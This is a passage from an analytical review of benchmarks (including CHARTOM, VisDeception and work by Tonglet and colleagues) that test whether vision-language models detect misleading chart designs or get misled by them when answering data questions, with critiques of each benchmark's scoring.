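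All eight models identified design errors better than reasoning errors. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an average F1 of 0.69 when only the chart was misleading and 0.50 when only the caption was. GPT-5 scored 0.67 and 0.53. These averages give common errors more weight.

The two groups of pairs also come from different sources, which could exaggerate the gap. The misleading captions are from tweets, while many of the misleading charts are from r/dataisugly, where people post conspicuously bad graphics. For the pairs with both kinds of error, the charts come from tweets, and Lalai and colleagues wrote the captions to contain particular reasoning errors. On these pairs, Gemini 3 Pro still did better on design errors (0.84) than on reasoning errors (0.66), as did GPT-5 (0.81 and 0.68). But GPT-5's advantage on design errors disappears if every type of error counts equally, which suggests that the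 advantage depends on a few common and easily recognised distortions.

The differences within each kind of error are larger than the difference between the two kinds. The table gives results on the whole benchmark for nine of the 14 errors.

| Error | Gemini 3 Pro: recall | Gemini 3 Pro: precision | GPT-5: recall | GPT-5: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Design* | | | | |
| Dual axes | 99% | 81% | 97% | 82% |
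| Truncated axis | 85% | 54% | 62% | 49% |
| Values shown as area or volume | 68% | 74% | 77% | 70% |
| Inverted axis | 50% | 48% | 11% | 23% |
| Unclear encoding | 68% | 29% | 83% | 23% |
| *Reasoning* | | | | |
| Unsupported causal claim | 73% | 69% | 85% | 56% |
| Cherry-picking | 54% | 44% | 80% | 39% |
| Arbitrary threshold | 40% | 73% | 50% | 64% |
| Ignored statistical nuance | 50% | 6% | 98% | 7% |

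The models nearly always found a second vertical axis, which is easy to see. To find an inverted axis, a model must read the tick labels and notice which way the values increase. GPT-5 found only 11% of inverted axes, even with a definition in the prompt. It was far better at finding unsupported causal claims, which often contain telltale wording, so a reasoning error can be easier to catch than a design error.

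Results also depended on where the caption came from. An arbitrary threshold is a cut-off with no sound basis, as when someone notes in a caption that a country has 56 million people and concludes that the virus is "just gone". GPT-5 found 93% of arbitrary thresholds in the captions that Lalai and colleagues wrote and 16% of those in captions from tweets. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 79% and 9%. The error may be plainer in the researchers' captions, or the labels on the tweets may be less reliable. In either case, the overall scores for reasoning errors would probably be lower if all the captions came from tweets.

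False alarms remained common, with GPT-5 reporting at least one error in 70% of the clean pairs and Gemini 3 Pro in 53%. Only two small versions of Qwen2.5-VL accepted most clean pairs, and they also missed most of the errors. The version with extra training on questions about chart data was slightly worse at detection than the one without it (an overall F1 of 0.24 against 0.27). Lalai and colleagues did not test whether that training had improved its answers to data questions.

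Most false alarms involved vague categories. On clean pairs, GPT-5 wrongly reported unclear encoding 43% of the time and neglect of statistical nuance 31% of the time, but a truncated axis only 5% of the time and an inverted axis 2%. Complaints about clarity or nuance are as debatable as the "Small Size" labels in the test by Seto and colleagues. The open prompt used by Blasilli and Angelini lets a model answer "misleading" for any of these reasons, which may help explain why so many clean tweets were called misleading.

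Models therefore cannot be assumed to detect every kind of misleading chart when asked. When the prompt defines the distortions, the better models reliably recognise dual axes and often recognise truncated ones. They recognise inverted axes much less reliably, although an inverted axis can reverse the answer to a question about a trend. If GPT-5 read a falling line on such a chart as a falling quantity, the most likely explanation would be that it had not noticed the inversion. Showing that a model is misled by a distortion it can detect requires evidence that it detects the distortion, and an open question with no list gives much weaker evidence of this.

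## CHARTOM: one chart, a question about the data and a question about deception

*CHARTOM* (Bharti, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) comes close to testing detection and data questions on the same charts. Every chart in the benchmark comes with a FACT question, which is an ordinary question about the data, and a MIND question about how many people the chart will mislead.

CHARTOM's pairing of questions comes from research on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally hides a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. An observer has to know that the marble is in the box and also predict that Sally will look in the basket. Bharti and colleagues apply the same idea to charts. A misleading chart often contains the correct data, so a model could read the data correctly and still fail to predict what a hurried person would conclude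 from the chart.

### How the charts were made

The benchmark has 112 charts in 56 pairs, each with a clean and a misleading version of the same data. Rho, Rau and colleagues (2024) describe its design and the experiment with human participants that it is based on in *Various Misleading Visual Features in Misleading Graphs*. They chose 14 combinations of chart type and distortion, such as a line chart with an inverted axis, and drew four pairs for each. The charts are line, bar and pie charts, scatter plots and maps. A careful reader can recover the data from either version, so the FACT question has the same correct answer for both.

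The answer to a FACT question is a number, a ranking of pie chart slices or a multiple-choice selection. The multiple-choice options include the correct answer, the answer a misled reader would give and others that are obviously wrong, so for these questions, at least, we can tell a misled reader from one who made some other mistake.

### One chart through both questions

One pair of charts shows 250 dogs adopted in 2018 and 300 in 2019. On the misleading version, the vertical axis starts at 240. The FACT question is how much food the dogs adopted in 2019 eat in their lifetimes, if those adopted in 2018 eat 1 million bags. The correct answer is 300 / 250 = 1.2 million bags. The 2019 bar rises 60 units above the baseline and the 2018 bar only 10, so someone who compares their heights will answer 6 million.

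For the MIND question, the model receives the chart and the FACT question and must predict the fraction of "typical university students" the chart will mislead when they answer that question. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, then a written justification.

The correct MIND answer is based on how 68 students answered the FACT question. For each chart, Bharti and colleagues calculated a Human Misleadingness Index (HMI), the share of students who failed to give an acceptable answer. They did not ask the students how misleading the charts were, because people misled by a chart are poor judges of that.

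For a numerical question, they set the limit of what is acceptable at the geometric mean of the correct answer and the nearest answer that a mistaken strategy would produce. They considered two such strategies, comparing the bar heights (6) and "skimming", which means copying the height of the second bar from the axis (300). On the misleading chart, the limit is:

√(1.2 × 6) ≈ 2.68

Anything below 2.68 counts as approximately correct. The students' answers were as follows.

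| Answer, in millions of bags | Clean chart | Misleading chart |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1.2 | 24 | 22 |
| Another number below 2.68 | 32 | 26 |
| 5 or 6 | 0 | 11 |
| 250, 300 or 345 | 10 | 7 |
| 3, 30 or 56 | 2 | 2 |

Twenty of the 68 students gave an unacceptable answer on the misleading chart, for an HMI of 0.29, and 12 did on the clean chart, for an HMI of 0.18. A model has to predict these HMI values.

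Only 11 of the 20 students who failed on the misleading chart gave an answer that seems to come from the bar heights. Seven answered 300, which was about as common a mistake on the clean chart. The truncated axis therefore misled about 16% of the students, while the "correct" answer to the MIND question is 29%. Bharti and colleagues call the HMI a surrogate for how misleading a chart is, and reasonably attribute the rise in HMI from the clean chart to the misleading one to the distortion. But the model has to predict each chart's HMI, not the rise, and the HMI also includes every other kind of mistake.

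### What the students found misleading

Rho and colleagues recruited 78 undergraduates at an American university and excluded ten who failed simple attention checks. Each student saw all 112 charts, with the two versions of a pair in different halves of the session. An instructional video told them to extract the information quickly, as they would while scrolling through social media. They finished in 25 minutes on average, or about 13 seconds per question. The MIND prompt doesn't mention any hurry, and because of that omission, a model whose predictions assume students work carefully, as in an exam, will predict too few errors on some charts.

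The table shows the HMI for nine of the 56 pairs.

| Distortion | Chart type | HMI, clean | HMI, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven intervals on the horizontal axis | Line | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Inverted vertical axis | Line | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Dual axes | Line | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| Logarithmic vertical axis | Scatter | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| Truncated axis | Line | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Truncated axis | Bar | 0.18 | 0.29 |
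| Inverted colour scale | Map | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Compressed vertical axis | Bar | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 3D effect with one slice pulled out | Pie | 0.66 | 0.99 |

Nearly everyone missed the uneven time intervals, but the compressed axis, which extends far above the data, did no harm. The FACT question may explain the second result. If a compressed axis still starts at zero, it shrinks both bars in proportion, so estimating their ratio by eye gives the same answer as calculating it. The chart might have misled more people if the question had been whether the difference is large. The map question is whether Wisconsin or Florida has the higher foreign-born population, which some students could have answered without looking at the map.

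Rho and colleagues describe the effect of truncated axes as negligible, which seems to understate it. Across their four pairs of bar charts testing truncation, accuracy fell from 86.7% on the clean versions to 61.0% on the misleading ones. They report an odds ratio of about 1.4, but those accuracies give an odds ratio of about 4.2, a medium effect on their own scale. The ratio of the two accuracies is about 1.4, so they may have reported that as the odds ratio. The HMI is unaffected because it uses only the share of wrong answers.

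### How the models did

Bharti and colleagues tested ten models on both questions in a June 2025 version of the paper. They suggest counting a numerical FACT answer as correct if it is within 10% of the true value, so any answer from 1.08 to 1.32 is correct for the dog question. For the MIND question, they suggest scoring models by mean squared error, the average of (prediction − HMI)² over the charts. For the truncated dog chart, a prediction of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.26, and a prediction of 0.3 has an error of almost zero.

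The distortions misled all ten models on the FACT questions, as they had misled the students. For the MIND questions, Bharti and colleagues compared charts with an HMI of at least 0.5, which had misled most students, with the rest. Every model predicted more errors, on average, for the more misleading charts, but the predicted difference was much smaller than the real one. The models predicted too few errors on the more misleading charts and too many on the others. Bharti and colleagues conclude that the models lack discriminative power.

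The same small difference in averages could also come from a model that ranks the charts correctly but keeps all its predictions between 0.3 and 0.5. Such a model can tell which charts are more misleading and only underestimates how much they differ. The mean squared error doesn't separate these cases well either. Going by the accuracies that Rho and colleagues publish for each distortion, a model that ignored the charts and always answered 0.31 would have a mean squared error of only about 0.1. A rank correlation between the predictions and the HMI would be a useful addition.

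Bharti and colleagues break down the FACT errors by model and by group of distortions, and they plot the MIND errors for individual charts, but they do not pair a model's two answers about the same chart. Suppose a model misreads 28 of the 56 misleading charts and predicts a high rate of human error for 28. These could be the same 28 charts, or the model could misread only the charts for which it does not predict a high rate of human error. The totals would be the same in both cases, so distinguishing them would require a table that crosses the two outcomes chart by chart.

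There is some reason to expect the second pattern. If a model wrongly answers 6 million to the dog question, it has no basis for predicting that many students will get it wrong, so its error on the FACT question would cause an error on the MIND question. But a model might have learned from books about visualisation that people misjudge 3D pies, and so predict their errors well while misjudging the slices itself.

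Later work has mostly used CHARTOM for its data questions. In *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025) included its charts, but not the MIND question, in a test of 19 VLMs released in 2023 and 2024. The models answered 48% of the questions correctly on the clean charts and 22% on the misleading ones, compared with 89% and 49% for the students. The distortions clearly lowered the models' accuracy, but the models also got about half of the questions on the clean charts wrong, so many of their errors on the misleading versions are probably unrelated to the distortion.

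Those figures exaggerate the students' lead, because the scoring was stricter for the models. Twenty of the 56 questions ask for a number, and Tonglet and colleagues accepted a model's answer only if it was within 5% of the true value. On the truncated dog chart, 71% of the students gave an answer that counted as acceptable for the HMI, but 49% were within the 10% margin that Bharti and colleagues suggest for models, and about 40% were within 5%.

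Models and people also had trouble with different distortions. Students answered 16% of the questions on dual-axis charts correctly, while the models averaged 35.5% on this distortion. The students got 91.5% right on charts that use pictures as bars, while the models averaged 7.4% on the category in which Tonglet and colleagues place such charts. The model averages include charts from other collections, so the comparisons are not exact. Even so, a model that predicted human errors from its own difficulties would greatly overestimate them on pictorial bars.

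All these scores come from models that are at least a generation old, and no one seems to have published results for both questions on 2026 models. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review, describes the benchmark but adds no scores. Bharti and colleagues share the charts only on request, to keep them out of training data. This makes the benchmark more trustworthy for new models, but it may also have discouraged people from running it. In 2026, Seto and colleagues tested newer models on a true detection question, but with other charts.

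### Predicting a mistake and detecting a distortion

The MIND question differs from a detection question because the correct answer depends on how people behave. The compressed bar chart is distorted, but the correct prediction is that only 6% of students will fail. The clean version of the pie chart in the last row of the table has no distortion, but 66% of students failed to put its slices in the right order. A model that called the first chart distorted and the second undistorted would be right about both, but if it turned those answers into predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, it would do very badly on the MIND question.

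The right prediction also depends on the question the students answer. If they were asked only which year had more dog adoptions, the truncated axis would mislead almost nobody, since the taller bar does represent the larger number. The HMI would be close to zero, but a good answer to a detection question would still mention that the axis starts at 240.

Only the MIND prompt also mentions students being misled, which is a cue that the chart may be deceptive.

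Seto and colleagues argue that identifying a chart's misleading elements is the more essential skill, and that answering questions about a misleading chart requires it. The dog chart is a counterexample, since a model can divide 300 by 250 without noticing where the axis starts.

The written justification is the part of the MIND answer closest to detection. Bharti and colleagues provide a file that records the distortion in each misleading chart, and suggest comparing the model's explanation with it. On the dog chart, a model might predict 0.9 "because the axis starts at 240", which would show that it had found the distortion but overestimated its effect. Another might make an almost perfect prediction of 0.3 on the grounds that students are careless with word problems, without detecting the distortion.

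## VisDeception: questions about the data with no hint of deception

Mahbub and colleagues ask VLMs about the data in charts without hinting that a chart may be misleading. In their 2025 short paper, they compared models' answers on clean and misleading charts. In July 2026, they turned this work into a benchmark, VisDeception, with a correct answer for every question. In both papers, they score only the answers. But the models also write explanations, some of which mention the distortion, and these give some evidence of whether a model that notices a distortion then answers correctly.

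### Ten models and 16,000 answers

Mahbub and colleagues presented the short paper at IEEE VIS, a visualisation conference, in November 2025. For it, they drew 800 pairs of charts, 100 for each of eight distortions, using real data tables from ChartQA, an existing benchmark. The two versions in each pair had the same colours, layout and lettering.

Each prompt contained one chart and a multiple-choice question with seven ordered options. The model had to choose an option and justify it briefly. Five proprietary and five open-weight models each responded to all 1,600 charts, giving 16,000 responses.

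Mahbub and colleagues counted a model as misled if its answer changed between the two versions. They then applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether those in one direction outweigh those in the other. Inverted axes shifted the answers of all ten models, altered aspect ratios those of nine, truncated axes those of seven, and 3D pie charts those of three.

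In one of the inverted charts, GDP rises between 1984 and 2003 while the line falls. The models had to say how strongly they agreed that the trend showed an overall increase. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet strongly disagreed. Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly agreed, explaining that the axis was inverted and the values rose from about 6 to about 30.

Mahbub and colleagues examined Gemini's responses to all 100 inverted charts and found that it identified the inversion in 79. The open-weight models never identified it. Gemini was asked only a question about the data, so this is a rare measure of how often a model detects deception without being told to look for it.

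Even so, the inverted axes shifted Gemini's answers by a statistically significant amount. Gemini may have been misled only on the 21 charts where it missed the inversion, or it may also have been misled on some charts where it noticed the inversion. Comparing the answers that mention the inversion with those that don't would settle this, but the paper gives only the 79% figure.

Counting changed answers can also make a model look robust when its answers barely depend on the charts. On truncated axes, two open-weight models, LLaVA and InternLM, have a z-value of −1.00 (the z-value shows how one-sided the changes are), which is what the test gives when one answer out of 100 changes. Mahbub and colleagues conclude that open-weight models were less sensitive to truncated axes than proprietary ones, but a model that chose the same option for nearly every bar chart would produce the same result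 without reading any of them.

### Adding a correct answer

A model can misread the clean chart too, so a changed answer may be an improvement. Suppose the correct answer is option 3, and a model chooses option 5 on the clean chart and option 3 on the misleading one. The 2025 rule counts the model as misled by the distortion, although its answer on the misleading chart is correct. A model that wrongly chooses option 6 on both charts counts as robust.

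For VisDeception, Mahbub and colleagues therefore compute the correct answer to each question from the data table. In the thesis that covers the same work, Mahbub (2026), in *Towards Robust and Coherent Data Visualization Generation with Vision–Language Models*, explains that the aim is to separate two kinds of error, those a model makes on any chart and those that the distortion adds. The measure is called the Deception Score:

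Deception Score = (1/*N*) × Σ ( |*M* − *G*| − |*O* − *G*| )

Here *G* is the number of the correct option, *O* is the option the model chooses on the clean (original) chart, *M* is the option it chooses on the misleading chart, and the sum runs over all *N* pairs. In the paper's example, the correct option is 3, and the model chooses 4 on the clean chart and 6 on the misleading one. Its error grows from 1 to 3, so the pair contributes 2 to the sum. The table shows other possible answers to the same question.

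| Clean chart | Misleading chart | Answer changed? | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | Yes | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| 5 | 3 | Yes | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| 2 | 4 | Yes | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 6 | 6 | No | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| 3 | 3 | No | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Some models' answers shifted without getting worse. On bubble charts, the answers of Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, shifted more consistently than those of any other model (p = 0.000003). Yet its Deception Score for those charts is −0.26, so the distortion slightly improved its answers on average. Perhaps the model underestimates differences between bubbles on clean charts, and the distortion partly corrects for this by exaggerating them. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers on 3D pies also shifted significantly, with a Deception Score of exactly 0.

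The Wilcoxon test can also miss large errors, because shifts in opposite directions cancel. In a set of 100 charts with inverted axes, 60 might show rising values and 40 falling ones. A model that read every line the wrong way round, moving four options on each chart, would have a Deception Score of 4 but a z-value of only about −2, which is barely significant. This probably explains why Claude Haiku 4.5 has a z-value of just −2.52 on inverted axes, even though the distortion moves its answers more than two options further from the truth.

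Gains and losses can also cancel out in the Deception Score. The average over the five pairs in the table is 0 because the answer that improved offsets the one that got worse. A positive score does not show how many charts misled the model either. A score of 0.5 could mean that half the charts each made the answer worse by one option, or that an eighth of them made it worse by four.

The score also does not distinguish misled answers from other errors. If the correct option on a truncated bar chart is 3, option 5 fits the exaggerated difference between the bars and option 1 treats them as equal, but both count as an error of 2.

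A model that ignores the chart and always chooses the same option scores 0, the same as a perfect reader. Qwen3-VL-2B scores 0 for both truncated axes and dual axes, with no test result for either, evidently because none of its answers changed. A model that already does badly on clean charts also has less room to get worse. Mahbub and colleagues say they report the errors on clean and misleading charts separately to deal with this, but their tables give only the difference.

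### What the benchmark asks

VisDeception still has eight categories of distortion with 100 pairs each, but Mahbub and colleagues added unsuitable colours on maps and merged two kinds of unsuitable encoding into one category. They also added variants, such as bar charts with a break in the middle of the axis. They made most of the charts with plotting software and edited some by hand where the software could not produce the distortion. Each misleading chart differs from its clean version by a single change.

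They also rewrote the questions. The thesis gives the wording in full, and the table shortens it.

| Distortion | Charts | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated axis | Bar charts | How large is the difference between the two bars? |
| Inverted axis | Line charts | What is the overall trend? |
| Aspect ratio | Line charts | How large is the biggest fluctuation compared with the change from start to end? |
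| Dual axes | Line charts | How similar are the two trends? |
| 3D projection | Pies and donuts | How many times larger is the largest segment than the next largest? |
| Size out of proportion to value | Bubble and scatter charts | How do the two quantities compare? |
| Unsuitable encoding | Line and bar charts | What is the overall trend? |
| Unsuitable colours | Maps | How different are the values of two regions? |

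The aspect-ratio question is a weak test of whether the distortion misleads a model. Stretching a line chart vertically makes its fluctuations and its overall change taller by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. A model that judged the ratio by eye would still be right. In 2025 the question was how strong the trend looked, and nine of the ten models shifted their answers. With the new question, only one model did. Mahbub and colleagues describe the effect of aspect ratio as limited, but the change of question is a likelier explanation for the small effect than robustness in the models. The compressed bar chart in CHARTOM was harmless for a similar reason.

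The options for truncated axes have a different fault, which is that they define the difference between two bars in two ways. Options 2 to 6 define it as a share of the larger value, so values of 100 and 115 differ by 13% and the correct answer is option 3 (10% to less than 25%). If the axis starts at 90, the bars are 10 and 25 units tall, a difference of 60% of the taller bar, which matches option 5 (50% to less than 75%). But option 7 covers differences of "100% or more" and adds that one bar is then at least double the other. The taller bar is two and a half times the height of the shorter one, so option 7 fits too. The same misreading therefore adds 2 or 4 to the score, depending on which definition a model follows.

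Questions about trends are also slightly inconsistent. The options define the size of a trend by how much of the vertical axis it covers, but in one of Mahbub's examples the correct answer comes from dividing the change by the highest value:

(231.77 − 86.5) / 231.77 ≈ 63%

That makes it a "moderate increase", and measuring the change against the axis gives the same option here. The two methods could give different options if an axis started well above zero or extended far above the data. A careful model's answer might then be off by an option or two, often on both versions of a chart, so this can't account for the large effect of inverted axes.

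It could matter more for lines drawn through unordered categories. The intended answer there is evidently "no clear trend", since the order of the categories is arbitrary, but the prompt defines that option as little or no net change. If the last category has a much higher value than the first, a model that applies the definition literally will report an increase and lose marks.

All the answer options give numerical limits, which may encourage models to read values off the axis and calculate. In ordinary use, a person might just ask whether one football club earns much more than another. The benchmark may therefore understate how often a truncated axis would affect answers to such loosely worded questions, even though it contains no cue that a chart is misleading.

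### Scores by distortion and by model

The table gives Deception Scores for seven of the ten models. A score of 1 means a model's answers were, on average, one option further from the correct answer on misleading charts than on clean ones.

| Distortion | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted axis | 1.97 | 2.19 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 1.99 | 2.57 | 2.11 |
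| Unsuitable encoding | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.68 | −0.17 | 1.80 |
| Size out of proportion | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.05 | −0.26 | 0.51 |
| Unsuitable colours | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.26 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.16 |
| Truncated axis | 0.38 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Dual axes | 0.25 | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| 3D projection | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
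| Aspect ratio | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.17 |

Inverted axes cause by far the largest errors. Reading a moderate increase (option 6) as a moderate decrease (option 2) is an error of four options, so GPT-4o's score of 1.97 is equivalent to reversing about half of the lines this way and answering the rest as it did on the clean charts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.18 is equivalent to four or five reversals in 100 charts. Every model outside the Gemini family scored at least 1.97.

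Much of the difference in overall scores therefore comes from the inverted axes. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.099 overall and Gemma 3 12B scores 0.323, but without the inverted axes their averages would be almost the same, at 0.09 and 0.08. Gemini 2.5 Pro's worst category is unsuitable colours, where it did about as badly as GPT-4o.

Averaging also makes Qwen3-VL-2B look better than it is. Its overall score of 0.251 is the third best (lower is better), but it does worse on inverted axes than all but one of the other models. The larger versions, with four, eight and 32 billion parameters, have overall scores of 0.561, 0.638 and 0.621. Mahbub and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not make models robust. That may be true, but the smallest model's low score is poor evidence for it. On two of the eight distortions, that model apparently gave identical answers to every pair.

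Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers about charts with truncated axes shifted strongly in the 2025 paper (a z-value of −5.6) but negligibly in the 2026 paper, where its Deception Score was −0.01. Mahbub and colleagues had also changed the options and added new types of truncation, so the two results are not directly comparable, and the later one does not show that the earlier shifts did no harm.

The 2026 paper reports its models and numbers inconsistently. Its list of tested models includes three versions of InternVL that are missing from the results, and omits Qwen3-VL-32B, which is in them. The text once calls the Claude model Haiku 3.5, but the tables list Haiku 4.5. In places the paper refers to 1,600 pairs, but the dataset has 800 pairs, or 1,600 images. The abstract gives the number of responses as 32,000, which matches ten models each responding to 1,600 images with two methods, but the introduction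 and conclusion give 48,000. These inconsistencies don't change the scores in the tables, but they make the scores harder to check.

Newer models have also replaced the ones in the tables. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Mahbub tests later models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on making animated charts in another chapter of the thesis. The scores for inverted axes may be much lower for current models, as they were for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

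### Describing the chart before answering

Mahbub and colleagues also tried to make the models more robust with a two-step method. The model first turns the chart into a structured description, in a format based on Vega-Lite, a language for specifying charts. The description includes the data values, how the chart represents them, the range and direction of the axes, and whether the chart is 2D or 3D. The model then answers the question using both the image and the description.

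The prompt for the first step does not tell the model to look for deception, but models often noted truncated axes, inverted scales and exaggerated aspect ratios anyway. Because the method records in writing what a model detected before it answered, it is useful for comparing detection with answers to data questions.

The prompt may still contain cues. According to the July paper, its example format includes an optional field called "visual_warnings", where a model can record anything noteworthy about the chart, but in the thesis, Mahbub says the models produced this field themselves. If the field was in the prompt, its name suggests that there may be something to warn about. Having to state the direction of an axis also draws attention to it, unlike answering an ordinary data question.

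The method lowered the overall Deception Score of eight of the ten models. The table starts with the model that improved most.

| Model | Direct answer | Two-step method | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.621 | 0.365 | −0.256 |
| GPT-4o | 0.502 | 0.255 | −0.247 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.561 | 0.339 | −0.222 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.422 | 0.228 | −0.194 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.530 | 0.395 | −0.135 |
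| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.638 | 0.513 | −0.125 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.323 | 0.211 | −0.112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.099 | 0.024 | −0.075 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.251 | 0.275 | +0.024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.109 | 0.135 | +0.026 |

Mahbub and colleagues highlight the 76% reduction for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that model had little room to improve. Qwen3-VL-32B and GPT-4o improved most in absolute terms. The increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash amounts to about five more reversed trends in 800 pairs, and since the paper gives no margins of error, it could easily be due to chance.

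A lower Deception Score also does not prove that a model's answers improved. The score is the error on misleading charts minus the error on clean ones, so it falls if the method makes the model worse on clean charts, which could happen when the description contains a wrong value. This alone is unlikely to explain GPT-4o's large improvement, but we would need the separate errors on clean and misleading charts to rule out any contribution.

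GPT-4o's score on inverted axes fell from 1.97 to 1.35, still much higher than its score on any other distortion. Its score fell from 0.41 to −0.07 on unsuitable colours and from 0.25 to 0 on dual axes. Qwen3-VL-32B improved more on inverted axes, from 2.11 to 0.95, but got worse on truncated axes, where its score rose from 0.15 to 0.30.

GPT-4o's remaining errors on inverted axes may have occurred because its descriptions missed the inversion, or because they recorded it but this didn't change the answer.

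It is also unclear which part of the description helps. A model might benefit from the written-out values, the stated direction of the axis, an explicit warning or its second look at the chart. Mahbub and colleagues did not test these separately, whereas some other methods supply only an extracted data table.

### Distortions recorded and then ignored

Mahbub and colleagues compared the outputs of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash on 50 misleading charts to see why the method helped Pro more. They found that Flash sometimes recorded a distortion but then answered without accounting for it, and sometimes made a mistake in the description.

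The clearest example is a line chart of GDP per capita with an inverted axis. The value rises, so the correct answer is a moderate increase. Flash described the axis as inverted, "with 0 at the top and increasing values downwards", but still answered "moderate decrease" with that description available. This is direct evidence that a model can describe a distortion and still give the misled answer on the same chart.

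Gemini 2.5 Pro also recorded the inversion and gave the right answer. Its description may have made answering easier because it included the statement that "downward slopes represent increases in value". Flash described the axis as counter-intuitive but not how it affected the slope, so it still had to work that out in the second step. Giving Flash Pro's description would show whether this difference matters.

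Mahbub and colleagues conclude that Flash relied on the chart's appearance. That is the most natural reading, but Flash's explanation refers to a decrease in the "actual" GDP per capita, so it may have tried to account for the inversion and got the direction wrong. Either way, it did not reach a correct answer from what it had recorded.

A 3D pie chart is a weaker example. Both models noted that the 3D effect could distort the slices. The largest slice was less than 1.25 times the size of the next, but Flash said it was more than five times as large. Pro said the two were equal, which is one option away from the correct answer. A model can correct its reading exactly if it knows an axis is inverted, but it can't work out the true size of a slice just from knowing that the pie is in 3D. Flash had also noted that the chart gave no precise values. Flash's answer is so far off that the 3D effect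 may not be the main cause of the error.

Flash made a different mistake on a bar chart with a break in the axis between 300 and 800. The question was how much the values for Russia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo differed. Both models read the Congo's value as 125 million hectares. Pro read Russia's value as 820 million. Flash noted the break but still misread Russia's value because of it, as about 325 million. On Flash's numbers, the difference is 62% of the larger value, so it chose option 5. With 820 million, the difference is 85%, and the correct answer is option 6.

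Flash misdescribed a map with unsuitable colours, placing most countries in the lowest range of values. It then answered that China and Slovakia did not differ, although they were at opposite ends of the scale. Pro wrote that populous countries such as China and India appeared to have the highest values, and then answered correctly. Pro may have relied partly on prior knowledge of those countries, as some students may have done with CHARTOM's map question.

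Mahbub concludes that detecting a misleading design is "not always sufficient", because the model must also use what it has detected. The examples support this but don't show how common the problem is. The papers and thesis describe four charts in detail, without saying how the researchers chose them or how many of the 50 fit each pattern. All 50 charts are misleading, so we also don't know how often the models write similar warnings about clean ones. The existing outputs should be enough to estimate the problem for inverted axes, since the structured descriptions can record an axis's direction, but Mahbub and colleagues don't report how often a model recorded an inversion and still read the trend backwards.

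## Attempts to correct the answers: warnings, data tables and redrawn charts

If a VLM gives the misled answer only because it overlooked the distortion, telling it about the distortion should correct the answer. In *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, Tonglet and colleagues tested this and five other ways to help models answer questions about a chart's data. They did not ask the models whether a chart was misleading.

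### Accuracy at the level of guessing

Before any corrections were tried, 19 VLMs from 2023 and 2024 answered 143 questions about misleading charts and 124 about clean ones. CHARTOM supplied 56 questions for each set. CALVI, a test of how critically people read charts, supplied 45 questions about misleading charts and 15 about clean ones. The remaining 42 questions about misleading charts used real examples from Lo and colleagues' collection, and the remaining 53 about clean charts came from the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test. Only the CHARTOM questions form a paired test, so part of the overall difference in accuracy may come from the questions rather than the distortions.

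The models averaged 26.4% on the misleading charts, close to the 25.6% expected from random guessing. On the clean charts, they averaged 50%, while guessing would score about 26%. Tonglet and colleagues calculate the guessing score by type of question. A guess has a 1/*n* chance of being right when there are *n* options, and a 1/*n*! chance when the task is to rank *n* items, so a guessed ranking of four pie slices has a 1 in 24 chance. Guesses at numerical answers count as zero.

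Models can have the same average accuracy as random guessing without answering at random. A model that always gave the answer that the misleading design suggests would score zero, and one that read a quarter of the charts correctly and was misled by the rest would score 25%. InternVL2.5-2B, a small open model, answered 19% of the multiple-choice questions about misleading charts correctly, below the 31% expected from guessing, so its errors were probably systematic.

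| Model | Misleading charts | Clean charts | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 19 models | 26.4% | 50.3% | 23.8 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 16.1% | 44.4% | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o | 36.4% | 64.5% | 28.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.9% | 71.8% | 31.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.0% | 66.9% | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 53.2% | 81.5% | 28.3 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 89.5% | 33.6 |

The last three models date from 2025, and Tonglet and colleagues call those results preliminary. (They name GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in the text but list GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the results.) The newer models did better on both sets, but the gap remained.

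Stronger models did better on some distortions but not on others. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and InternVL2.5-38B answered 52% to 62% of the questions about truncated axes correctly, while 14 of the other 15 models stayed below 30%. On inverted axes, GPT-4o scored 31%, Claude 42% and LLaVA-7B 46%, even though LLaVA-7B was the weakest of the 19 models on ChartQA, which asks about ordinary charts. There were only 26 inverted charts, so LLaVA-7B's lead over Claude means little, but general skill at reading charts evidently did not help much with this distortion.

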